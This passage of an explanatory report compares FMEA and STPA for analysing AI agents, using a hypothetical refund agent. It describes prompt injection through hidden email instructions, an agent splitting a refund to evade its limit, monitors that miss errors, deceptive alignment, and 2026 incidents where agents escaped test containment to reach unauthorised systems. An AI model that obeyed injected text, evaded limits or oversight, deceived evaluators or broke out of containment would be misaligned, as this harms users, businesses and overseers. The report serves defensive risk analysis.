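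Court and colleagues prefer remedies that come before the review. They propose default margins for each institution and a warning when a user changes one. An FMEA can also lead to such changes. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, another group changed the software's interface and user training, as well as its checks, after analysing automated planning.

### A worksheet for the refund agent

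The payment company can take its worksheet's columns for causes, signals and controls from Pan and colleagues, and the effects column from the ordinary FMEA. At first, the company relies on the agent's written instructions and on a second model, the checker, which reads each decision before it takes effect.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Signal | Control to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cites an outdated policy | The policy library still contains last year's version | A customer gets money she is not owed, or is refused money she is owed | The version number in the reply is not the current one | Remove old versions; have a program compare version numbers before the reply goes out |
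| The agent exceeds its refund limit | The limit is only a sentence in its instructions, and it splits one refund into two | The shop loses money | The refunds for one order add up to more than $200 | Make the payment program refuse anything above $200 per order |
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in an email | The model reads the email and its own instructions as one text | A thief receives refunds or other customers' data | The refund goes to a new card, or the agent opens an unrelated order | Pay only the original card; give the agent access only to the sender's orders |
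| The checker misses the agent's error | It is the same model and reads the same policy | A wrong decision takes effect with an approval attached | Staff find errors in a random sample of approved decisions | Check against the payment record; send large or unusual refunds to a person |

The first row has a well-known precedent, which Pan and colleagues cite. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal decided the case in 2024.

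The remedy in the second row changes the kind of failure. When the limit is only a sentence in the instructions, the agent's compliance depends on how a model interprets that sentence in each new situation. Once the payment program enforces the limit, the agent may still request $350, but the program will reject the request. The remaining risk is an ordinary bug that ordinary tests can find. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted program. The wording of the limit also matters, because a limit of $200 per refund would permit two refunds of $175 on the same order.

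The third row describes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models don't reliably separate their instructions from other text. It also reports a test of 30 agents on 1,054 cases. One agent, built on GPT-4, obeyed the planted instruction about one time in four. That model dates from 2023, so the figure may be a poor guide to current models, and the company has to test its own agent.

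Syed and colleagues also rate the severity of twelve failures, such as an agent deleting files still in use because their names contain the word "old". They describe the ratings as their own illustrative judgements. One of the four rating criteria is how easily people could detect the failure before it does harm, so a team that copied the ratings into a worksheet with a separate detection column would count detection twice.

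The last row is about a control rather than the agent. A checker that misses errors does harm only when the agent makes them, so the effect of this failure depends on a second one, as with the backup that nobody could restore.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

The payment company can run the agent on test emails and count its mistakes, which is more than most FMEA teams can do. As with the test payments described earlier, 300 runs without a mistake rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If the agent handles 10,000 emails a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 mistakes a day.

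| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A system that gets a perfect score on 300 emails could therefore still make a hundred wrong decisions a day. The company needs about 30,000 runs without an error to claim the lowest class on the hospital scale, under 0.01%.

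Kisling and colleagues based their occurrence ratings for program errors on about 500 scans where they could. In their example, an error that occurred twice has a rate of 0.4% and is rated 6. With so few events, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If an error never occurred, they estimated its rating from experience. The 4 they gave for a program that aims at the wrong point seems to be one such estimate. A single error in 500 scans would be a rate of 0.2%, which is a 5 on the same scale, and even 500 scans without an error cannot rule out a rate of 0.6%.

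These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty emails run ten times each are not 300 independent tests, because an email that the agent handles well once will probably go well again. Repeating a test still helps show whether the agent is consistent. Emails that engineers make up tend to be clearer than the ones customers write, so a random sample of last month's customer emails makes a better test.

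Rare situations need separate tests. Suppose one email in fifty asks for more than $200. A sample of 300 emails then contains about six such requests, and if the agent stays within its limit on all six, the company can rule out only failure rates above 39%. The company could test 300 requests for more than $200 instead. If the agent never exceeded its limit, the company could conclude that it does so in at most 1% of such requests, which is 0.02% of all emails, or two a day. Groups of customers need separate tests for the same reason. If the sample includes 30 emails from people writing in a second language and the agent handles them all correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

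A sample of ordinary emails can't provide an occurrence rating for hidden instructions, because an attacker decides how many to send and keeps the wording that works. The company can measure how often its agent obeys a collection of known attacks. Even at a rate of 1%, a thief who can send 300 different emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent obeys none of the known attacks, that result covers only the attacks in the collection. For this row, limiting what the agent could do if it obeyed is more useful than debating how often it will obey.

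Somebody also has to decide whether each run went well. A program can check the refund limit by comparing two numbers. For the policy row, a person may need a minute to read each reply, so 30,000 replies would take 500 hours. Companies are likely to have another model judge the replies instead, and its errors will then affect the estimate.

After launch, the company can rate occurrence from real failures, provided it also counts the emails. Pan and colleagues show why, using California's records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during test drives. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that its rate was only about a seventh of Zoox's (0.083 per thousand miles against 0.593). Collections of AI incidents usually don't record how much each system was used, so a team can take failure modes from them but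 not occurrence ratings.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and the checker misses 5% of the wrong ones. Then five wrong decisions reach customers each day. This estimate holds only if the 5% applies to the errors this agent makes. If the company measured it on errors that its engineers invented, the checker may do much worse on the real ones. If it misses 60% of those, 60 wrong decisions reach customers each day, twelve times as many, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

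A gap this large is plausible when the two models are the same or have similar training. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities as if they were independent. Sharing documents also tends to make agents fail together. In the first row of the worksheet, the checker compares the reply with the outdated policy, finds that they match and approves the refund.

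The two-check method that Kim and colleagues developed for radiotherapy would not reveal errors that both checkers miss. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors, two successive checkers both miss the same 60, and each catches 95% of the other errors that reach it. The first catches 38 and the second catches the remaining 2. The formula then gives a detection rate of about 95% and a total of 40 errors, nearly all of them caught, although the other 60 have gone out to customers.

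People therefore have to review decisions that the checker approved. If staff review 1,000 approved decisions chosen at random and find six errors, about 0.6% of approved decisions are wrong. Reviewing only flagged decisions would not reveal the errors the checker missed. The company could also plant errors, as Court and colleagues did, but these should copy mistakes the agent has made.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted errors in documents for an AI system that assists with financial audits. They ran it 220 times on 120 sets of invented documents. The monitors' findings on documents with planted errors looked no different from those on clean ones. The system was at an early stage, and faults in how its parts fitted together masked the individual mistakes. One monitor found the same fault of this kind in every run.

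They sorted the findings with severity classes borrowed from FMEA and military safety practice. For the full risk assessment, they combined severity with probability and *exposure*, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, instead of a detection rating. The rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which left reviewers about a fortieth of the findings to check. This is useful if the critical findings are the right ones, but the monitors could not pick out the planted errors, so the results don't show that reviewers would have seen the errors that matter.

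The most dependable checks use information that the agent didn't use. For example, a program that reads the amount from the payment record is unaffected if the agent misreads an email. A checker built on a different model may also help, but the company should measure how much, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

### When to repeat the analysis

Pan and colleagues hold that test results support a claim about one exact configuration of a system. If its developers change the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow, they should document the change and retest whatever it affects. For the refund agent, this could mean:

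| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the old one | Every row, including the checker's |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Tests of decisions, limits and hidden instructions |
| New or revised policies | The policy row, and the checker if it reads the same library |
| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | A new list of what the agent must not do, and then the rows it affects |
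| New kinds of customers or a new language | The conditions of use and all occurrence estimates |

It is harder to tell what a change affects in an AI system than in ordinary software. Raji and colleagues point out that a model mixes its sources of data, so engineers cannot improve one behaviour in isolation. Extra training on Spanish emails might alter decisions about English ones. If in doubt, the company should rerun all the tests, which takes little work for those that a program can score.

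Some changes happen without any action by the company. For example, a supplier may update the model but keep its name. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of *drift*. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the training data, as when the shops start selling concert tickets. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a new consumer law extends the return period. The company can catch the supplier's updates by running a fixed set of test emails every week, but it needs fresh emails to detect drift.

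Mercolli and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep their own such test set, including faulty and deliberately misleading inputs, and run it after every software update. A test set becomes less informative with reuse. If engineers keep rewording the agent's instructions until it passes the same 300 test emails, the result no longer shows how well it will handle new ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

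Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires a risk management system for *high-risk* AI, the class of systems on which the law imposes the strictest duties short of a ban. The provider must maintain this process for as long as the AI system is in use. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the AI system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and take account of what it learns after the system is on the market.

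Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't mention FMEA, ratings or an RPN, and a provider may use any procedure that meets its requirements. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends FMEA to managers of AI projects in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* and lists the AI Act among the rules the method relates to. This is advice on how to comply, and a completed worksheet doesn't prove compliance. Some of the risks Article 9 covers arise when no part has failed, so an FMEA may address only some of what the law requires.

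The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

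An agent that handles shop refunds is probably not high-risk, since nothing on the Act's list closely resembles it. If the payment company later let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing people's creditworthiness, and Article 9 would probably apply from December 2027.

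## Whether FMEA can find the hazards of AI systems

Every row of the refund agent's worksheet starts with something that goes wrong, such as an old policy left in the library or a refund above the limit. The best-known objection to FMEA is that an accident can happen while every part of a system works as specified, an argument made by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson. If she is right, a team could examine every part, fill in every row correctly and still miss a serious hazard.

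### A night of wrong refunds

Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, starting at midnight. To save time, the refund agent reads the return policy from a stored copy, called a *cache*, which refreshes every morning at six. Until then, the agent pays refunds the shop no longer owes. If a thousand emails arrive that night and one in 25 concerns a purchase between 30 and 60 days old, the shop pays about 40 of these refunds.

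The hazard comes from the publishing and refresh schedules, which two people chose separately. The library published the policy at midnight, the cache refreshed at six, the agent correctly applied the policy it received, and the payment program paid amounts below the limit to the original cards. An engineer who compared each part with its specification would find no fault to repair.

Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in maintenance work. An assistant retrieves an old repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single part seems to have failed.

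This case counts as a failure in FMEA, but only because the team defined a function for the agent as a whole. The company wrote down that the agent must make the decision that the shop's current policy requires, and for six hours the agent did not. The worksheet also has a row for an agent that cites an outdated policy. If the team had listed only the function of the cache, "refreshes every day at six", it would have had no failure to write down.

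The existing row also has a different cause, an old file in the library, so its remedy of deleting old files would not have helped here. Its other remedy, a program that compares version numbers, would work only if the program read the current number from the library. If it read the cache instead, the numbers would match all night.

The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera might work as its maker intended but be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Pan and colleagues refer to the standard when they warn that counts of how often self-driving cars leave autonomous mode miss dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

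### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), in which the analyst looks for dangerous commands instead of broken parts. A *controller* is a person, team or program that gives commands, called *control actions*, and receives information back, called *feedback*. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method in four steps, which the payment company could apply to its agent.

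In step one, the analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is money that shops pay out by mistake. The hazard is that the agent can pay refunds under a policy that is no longer in force. Negating the hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not pay refunds under such a policy.

In step two, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The shop publishes its policy, the agent orders refunds from the payment program, and staff can pause the agent. The diagram also includes the feedback. The agent gets the policy from the cache, and staff get error alerts immediately and the refund totals the next morning.

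In step three, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. The analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe control action | The agent orders a refund | Staff pause the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The new policy is more generous, and the agent refuses a refund that the customer is now owed | The policy changes at midnight and nobody pauses the agent |
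| The controller gives the command, and this causes the harm | The agent pays a refund that the new policy excludes | Staff pause the agent when nothing is wrong, and customers miss their return deadlines |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the shop has received the goods | Staff pause the agent at nine, after the wrong refunds have gone out |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because a refund happens at once | Staff end the pause at five, an hour before the cache refreshes |

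At this stage the analyst ignores existing safeguards and does not ask about causes. In step four, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could happen. The agent pays under the old policy because the cache is out of date and the agent receives no sign of a newer version. Staff leave the agent running because their alerts count errors, and no program has reported one. The company could refresh the cache whenever a shop publishes a policy, or hold back each new policy until every copy has it. It could also alert staff to every policy change.

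The analyst found the midnight problem without suspecting the cache, because step three involves asking when an ordinary refund would do harm. The four questions narrow the search, but people still have to answer them, and in this case someone had to think of a policy change.

### What happened when people compared the methods

STPA's developers have reported clear successes in comparisons with other analyses. For an unmanned spacecraft that carries supplies to the International Space Station, STPA found all the causes that older methods had identified, plus others. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, it produced 19 safety requirements that the official analysis lacked. Sulaman (2019) points out in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Analysis Methods for Critical Systems* that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such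 as FMEA.

Sulaman and three co-authors therefore made their own comparison, using a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. He had already analysed the system with STPA. One co-author then carried out an FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the earlier results. The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21, and after matching the two lists they counted 30 distinct hazards.

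| | STPA only | FMEA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| of which software errors | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| of which component failures | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| of which errors in the interaction of components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| of which system errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| of which human errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hazard can belong to several types, so the columns add up to more than the totals. The table's counts are based on the study's item-by-item matching and its percentages, but the study's text and diagram give 13 shared hazards and 9 found by STPA alone. The discrepancy probably arises because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA rows, so the shared hazards number 11 in the STPA list and 13 in the FMEA list.

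Sulaman and his co-authors concluded that the types of hazard did not differ significantly and that the methods complemented each other. However, they found that STPA described causes, such as a signal that arrives too late, in more detail.

Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve the car braking unnecessarily. The FMEA has rows for brakes that fail to act and for a system that keeps running when it should stop, but none for unnecessary braking. The second of the four STPA questions directly addresses this hazard. However, the military's 1980 checklist of failure modes includes operation at the wrong moment, so an FMEA analyst who used that checklist could have found the hazard too.

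The real overlap is probably larger than 11, because the matching is debatable. The FMEA includes wrong readings from the radar and camera, and the STPA includes incorrect input from object detection. These look like the same hazard, but the study counts the first as found only by FMEA and the second as found only by STPA.

The study also provides little evidence about Leveson's main claim, because most of the causes in the STPA are failures, malfunctions and lost signals. According to the system description, a driver who steps in during automatic braking switches the system off for that situation. A driver who then brakes too gently could crash with every part working, and neither list includes this case. The closest entry in the STPA is an incorrect reset signal from the driver's brakes, but the hazard is rated negligible on the assumption that automatic braking would still prevent the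 crash.

### How much depends on the analyst

Each method had only one analyst, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and Sulaman had at most five in the field. STPA may help less experienced people keep up, or the two analysts may simply have noticed different things. The study did not measure how long either analysis took.

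The two hospital teams both used FMEA on the same antibiotic process, and only about a third of the failures each team identified appeared on the other's list. In the car study, two people using different methods had about half of their identified hazards in common. The systems are too different for a precise comparison, but two lists can clearly differ this much even when the method is the same.

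In an experiment in the same thesis, students in groups of three analysed a train door system. Seven groups used a traditional risk analysis, while in seven others each student took the role of system engineer, tester or member of the train staff. The groups with roles found 13.1 relevant risks on average, compared with 9.6 for the others, a statistically significant difference, but they considered their method harder. The groups came from different seminars, which may explain part of the result. An FMEA team could make a similar small change to its procedure, for example by asking one member to think as a customer and another as a thief.

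### STPA and frontier AI

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius analysed an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. He started from a list of 18 hazards and followed one, the loss of confidential data, through all four steps. The causes he found included a software bug and a shutdown that staff put off because of a deadline. The delayed shutdown involves no broken component. It happens because the people in charge have two conflicting goals and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

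Mylius compared the result with an existing *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. His analysis identified causes that the safety case had not made explicit. However, the safety case was presented as a sketch and was not meant to be complete, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius says that other systematic methods might produce similar results. His work supports using a systematic method over an unstructured discussion, but it doesn't show that STPA would do better than an FMEA, because he did not carry out an FMEA.

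Mylius also cites case studies by Rismani and colleagues, who used STPA to trace how unsafe control actions could lead to losses in narrower AI systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which an automated filter approves a disguised dangerous request and the human override comes too late. This example is an illustration in a table of methods, not a full analysis.

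### Failures nobody has thought of

An FMEA worksheet contains only the failures that its team thought of. The hospital teams overlooked omitted doses, even though nurses and doctors have always missed doses. A team analysing an AI agent has far less experience to draw on, because AI systems are new.

STPA reduces this problem because there are usually fewer losses than ways to fail. The payment company could probably list the main ones in an hour: losing money, customers' data or shops' trust, and breaking the law. The analyst then works back from those losses to the commands that could cause them, without first having to know how a model might go wrong.

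But an analyst who leaves out a loss at the start will also leave out everything that leads to it. If nobody at the payment company thinks of discrimination, no later step will reveal that the agent refuses refunds more often when customers write in a second language. Mylius took his hazards from an earlier threat model, so his analysis depended on how complete that model was.

The overlap calculation used for the antibiotic teams gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. The FMEA of the braking system covered 19 of the 30 identified hazards and the STPA covered 22, with 11 in common. That suggests a total of 19 × 22 ÷ 11, or 38 hazards, eight of which neither analysis found. If the real overlap is larger, the estimate falls. Two lists that agree closely could also miss the same hazards, as with the driver who brakes too gently.

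Mylius argues that nobody can be highly confident of having covered the significant risks without a systematic method. This is reasonable, but a systematic method isn't enough by itself to justify that confidence. Teams also need tests and incident reports to find what their analysis missed, whichever method they used.

### Agents that interact

The military's rule of tracing one failure at a time is a poor match for AI agents that work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own.

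Suppose the payment company adds a fraud agent that blocks suspicious refunds. The company judges the refund agent by how quickly it closes emails, and the fraud agent by how much money it saves. The refund agent approves a refund and closes the email, the fraud agent blocks the payment, and the customer writes again. Both agents score well, but the customer doesn't get the refund. Reid and colleagues call this *mixed motive dynamics*, in which each agent does well by its own measure but the group does badly.

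Their list has five more items. Errors can cascade from one agent to the next, and messages can lose information or get stuck in loops. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same input, and agents can reinforce each other's mistakes. Agents can also act on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do.

Reid and colleagues call all six *failure modes*, so FMEA's defenders can reply that a team could write a row for the connection between two agents just as it does for a disk. Pan and colleagues do this in their AI-FMEA table, which has rows for information lost between agents and for harmful group behaviour.

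Listing the interactions between agents in an FMEA is difficult because it takes so many rows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and six failure modes for each pair make 270 rows before the team has considered any group of three. Most of those rows would be unimportant, and a tired team could easily skip an important one. Drawing the system as controllers and feedback, as in STPA, helps the team see which connections carry commands and can therefore do the most damage.

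Ratings are a further problem, because errors in connected parts are not independent. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car in which researchers planted errors in three modules, two that detect objects and one that works out the car's position. They modelled the error rate of each module *m* at time *t* as

λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰(t) + Σ λₘₙ(t)

- **λₘ⁰(t)** is the rate of errors that start in the module itself.
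- **λₘₙ(t)** is the additional rate caused by earlier errors in another module *n*, and the sum runs over all the other modules.

This model described the errors better than models that treated the modules as independent. An FMEA gives each row one occurrence rating, which corresponds roughly to λₘ⁰. A module that rarely causes an error itself may still produce many because of its neighbours, and the rating would not show those errors.

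Reid and colleagues recommend finding such effects by testing the agents together, first in simulation and then with gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. In such a test, the payment company would discover the loop between its two agents within a day. An FMEA could help the company decide what to test, but the test would still be necessary.

### Attackers

Occurrence ratings are a poor guide to attacks, as the software worksheets showed. But in the comparison of the two methods on the braking system, the FMEA, unlike the STPA, included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device.

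The FMEA analyst gave the attack the highest severity on a five-point scale, but a 1 for occurrence and a 3 for detection. The resulting RPN of 15 was the lowest of the 21 rows. Sulaman and his co-authors use this row as an example of an RPN that can mislead. A team working down the list would have dealt with a warning light that fails to come on before it dealt with the attack.

This suggests keeping the rows of the FMEA worksheet and ignoring the risk priority number. STPA has no occurrence rating, so an attack cannot drop to the bottom of a list for being rare, but it also provides no way to decide which hazards to address first. Analysts also have to include attackers in an STPA deliberately. Mylius did so by starting from a threat model, while Reid and colleagues left hostile agents out of their analysis.

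### A model that behaves well only when tested

The hardest case for FMEA is a model that passes its tests and behaves differently in use. *Deceptive alignment* is the term for a model whose training has led it to appear to follow its developers' aims while it actually works towards others. Touzet and colleagues use it as their example of an FMEA row for AI, and extend the row with the three ratings:

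| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The mechanism meant to align the model, such as training on human feedback |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | The training process rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful actions that nobody asked for |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

In the last entry, Touzet and colleagues use "extremely low" to describe the chance of detection, which corresponds to a detection rating of 10 on the usual scale. A reader could easily misread it as a rating of 1, which would reduce the RPN to a tenth of its correct value.

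Even with the right number, a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection rating of 10 give an RPN of 200, not the "extreme" score that Touzet and colleagues expect. That is lower than the 243 for the payment company's wrongly rounded receipts. In the car industry's Action Priority table, the same ratings give a high priority, but if "low but not zero" were rated as an occurrence of 1 instead of 2, the catastrophe's priority would be low.

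It is also unclear what the occurrence rating measures. Certificates expire regularly, so a company can count how often renewal fails. But a particular model either has this flaw or doesn't, and all its copies are the same. "Low but not zero" therefore describes how strongly the experts suspect a flaw, not how often one occurs.

A deeper problem is that Touzet and colleagues justify the detection rating by saying that the deception is, by definition, not obvious. A flaw that a reviewer doesn't notice at a glance may still show up in a well-designed test. If the rating had to be 10 by definition, no new test could lower it, and it would not reflect the developer's checks.

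To estimate the detection rating, a developer would need models it knew to be flawed. It could train several to misbehave outside tests, run its usual checks on them and count how many it caught, much as researchers planted errors in radiotherapy plans. The count would apply to planted flaws, which may be easier to find than accidental ones.

Without such a count, a clean test result is hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer thinks there is a 10% chance its model has the flaw, and that its tests never raise a false alarm. A pass reduces that chance to about 0.6% if the tests catch 95% of flawed models, but only to about 8% if they catch 20%. An FMEA team that lowered the occurrence rating after a clean test would be assuming that the test works, even though it had recorded in the same row that the test hardly ever does.

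STPA doesn't solve this either. The analyst would treat "release the model" as a control action and note that it is unsafe if the test results are misleading. This leads to the useful precaution of setting limits on the model that hold even in that case, such as the payment program's rejection of any refund above $200. But an FMEA team can write the same limit in its controls column, and neither method can establish whether the model is deceptive.

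The row is still useful because it records a cause. If training rewards outputs that trick reviewers, a developer can give reviewers more time or an independent way to check the answers without agreeing on any of the three ratings. For the most severe risks, Touzet and colleagues want guarantees rather than ratings. They argue that today's models are too opaque for such guarantees, and call for research into systems that can be proved safe.

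### The case for keeping FMEA

Pan and colleagues think established reliability methods, including FMEA, can still be used for AI if engineers reinterpret the methods' terms. For an AI agent, a repair may mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions, and time in use may be measured in tool calls. Failure modes have to include problems with the agent's conduct, memory and connections to other programs. They also see an urgent need for new measurements and safeguards, particularly for systems that change themselves. They would treat each such change as a repair, with its own version number and a new round of tests.

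FMEA has practical advantages too. Many engineers and auditors already know the worksheet, and a reader can check it row by row. It records who is responsible for each action and why a failure was left alone. FMEA also has a step for deciding what to do first, and STPA has nothing comparable.

It is less certain whether FMEA takes less work than STPA. Two Google engineers worked part-time for five months to apply STPA to the reliability of one of the company's services. According to Mylius, they identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius presents the pilot as evidence that STPA can produce benefits early without a huge investment. If part-time meant half their hours, the pilot took about 800 hours, compared with the hospital researchers' estimate of 96 for an average FMEA. A Google service is probably much larger than a hospital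 procedure, so these figures don't show which method would take less work on the same system.

A team can use both FMEA and STPA. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine techniques for complex systems. The payment company could spend an afternoon on the first three steps of STPA and add each unsafe control action to its FMEA worksheet as a row. "The agent pays a refund that the new policy excludes" would go in the failure mode column, and the cache's schedule would go in the cause column. The team could then use the worksheet to assign each row an owner and a deadline, and to keep a record. In the braking study, the combined list was about a third longer than the STPA list alone, although some of that gain came from having a second person.

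### What the 2026 incidents add

In 2026 several AI companies reported that agents had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have contained them. Pan and colleagues use these incidents to illustrate all four levels of their framework. An agent got out to the network, kept acting outside the test, and affected systems it had no authority to touch, and people were not supervising the test environment closely enough.

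Their AI-FMEA has a row for this, called "evaluation-containment failure". The causes are reduced safeguards, an unintended connection to the outside, and test targets that overlap with real ones. The signals include traffic that crosses the boundary. The controls include a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation of the agent.

Pan and colleagues wrote the row after the incidents, so it doesn't show that an FMEA would have predicted them. An ordinary FMEA could at least have contained part of the row. A test environment's function is to keep the agent inside, so the most obvious way for it to fail is "lets traffic out". Under the Department of Defense's rule for safety devices, the analyst would also have assumed that the agent would try to leave.

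Other aspects fit Leveson's argument better. Developers had reduced or switched off some safeguards for the tests, which was a decision, not a malfunction. An agent that attacks a computer during a cybersecurity test is also doing what the test requires, and the harm depends on which computer it attacks. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each action's target and purpose with what the test permits, instead of looking only for suspicious commands. In STPA terms, reducing the safeguards is a control action that becomes unsafe when the network is open. An analyst who assessed the reduced safeguards and the open network in separate FMEA rows could have accepted both.

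### Where the two sides disagree

FMEA's critics and defenders agree that accidents can happen without a broken part, and that a team can write almost any hazard into a worksheet once somebody has thought of it. They disagree about what makes a team think of a hazard.

Much of the argument depends on what counts as a failure. Under the narrow definition, a part fails when it departs from its specification, so FMEA doesn't cover the night of wrong refunds. Pan and colleagues' broader definition does cover it, because it includes how the whole system behaves. But the team then needs a list of what is unacceptable, and the specifications of the parts don't contain one. One way to get it is to list losses and hazards, as in the first step of STPA. A broad enough FMEA therefore has to borrow the part of STPA that FMEA's critics consider most important.

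The remaining disagreement is about how teams would use the methods. Leveson's supporters expect a team that starts with individual parts to spend its time on them and reach the interactions late or never. FMEA's defenders expect a team to do better work with a familiar method than with an unfamiliar one. Both expectations are plausible, and an experiment could test them. Several teams of similar experience would analyse the same AI agent for the same number of hours, half with each method, and researchers would compare their lists with what went wrong over the following year. Sulaman and his co-authors, whose own comparison had one person per method, also call for further experiments.
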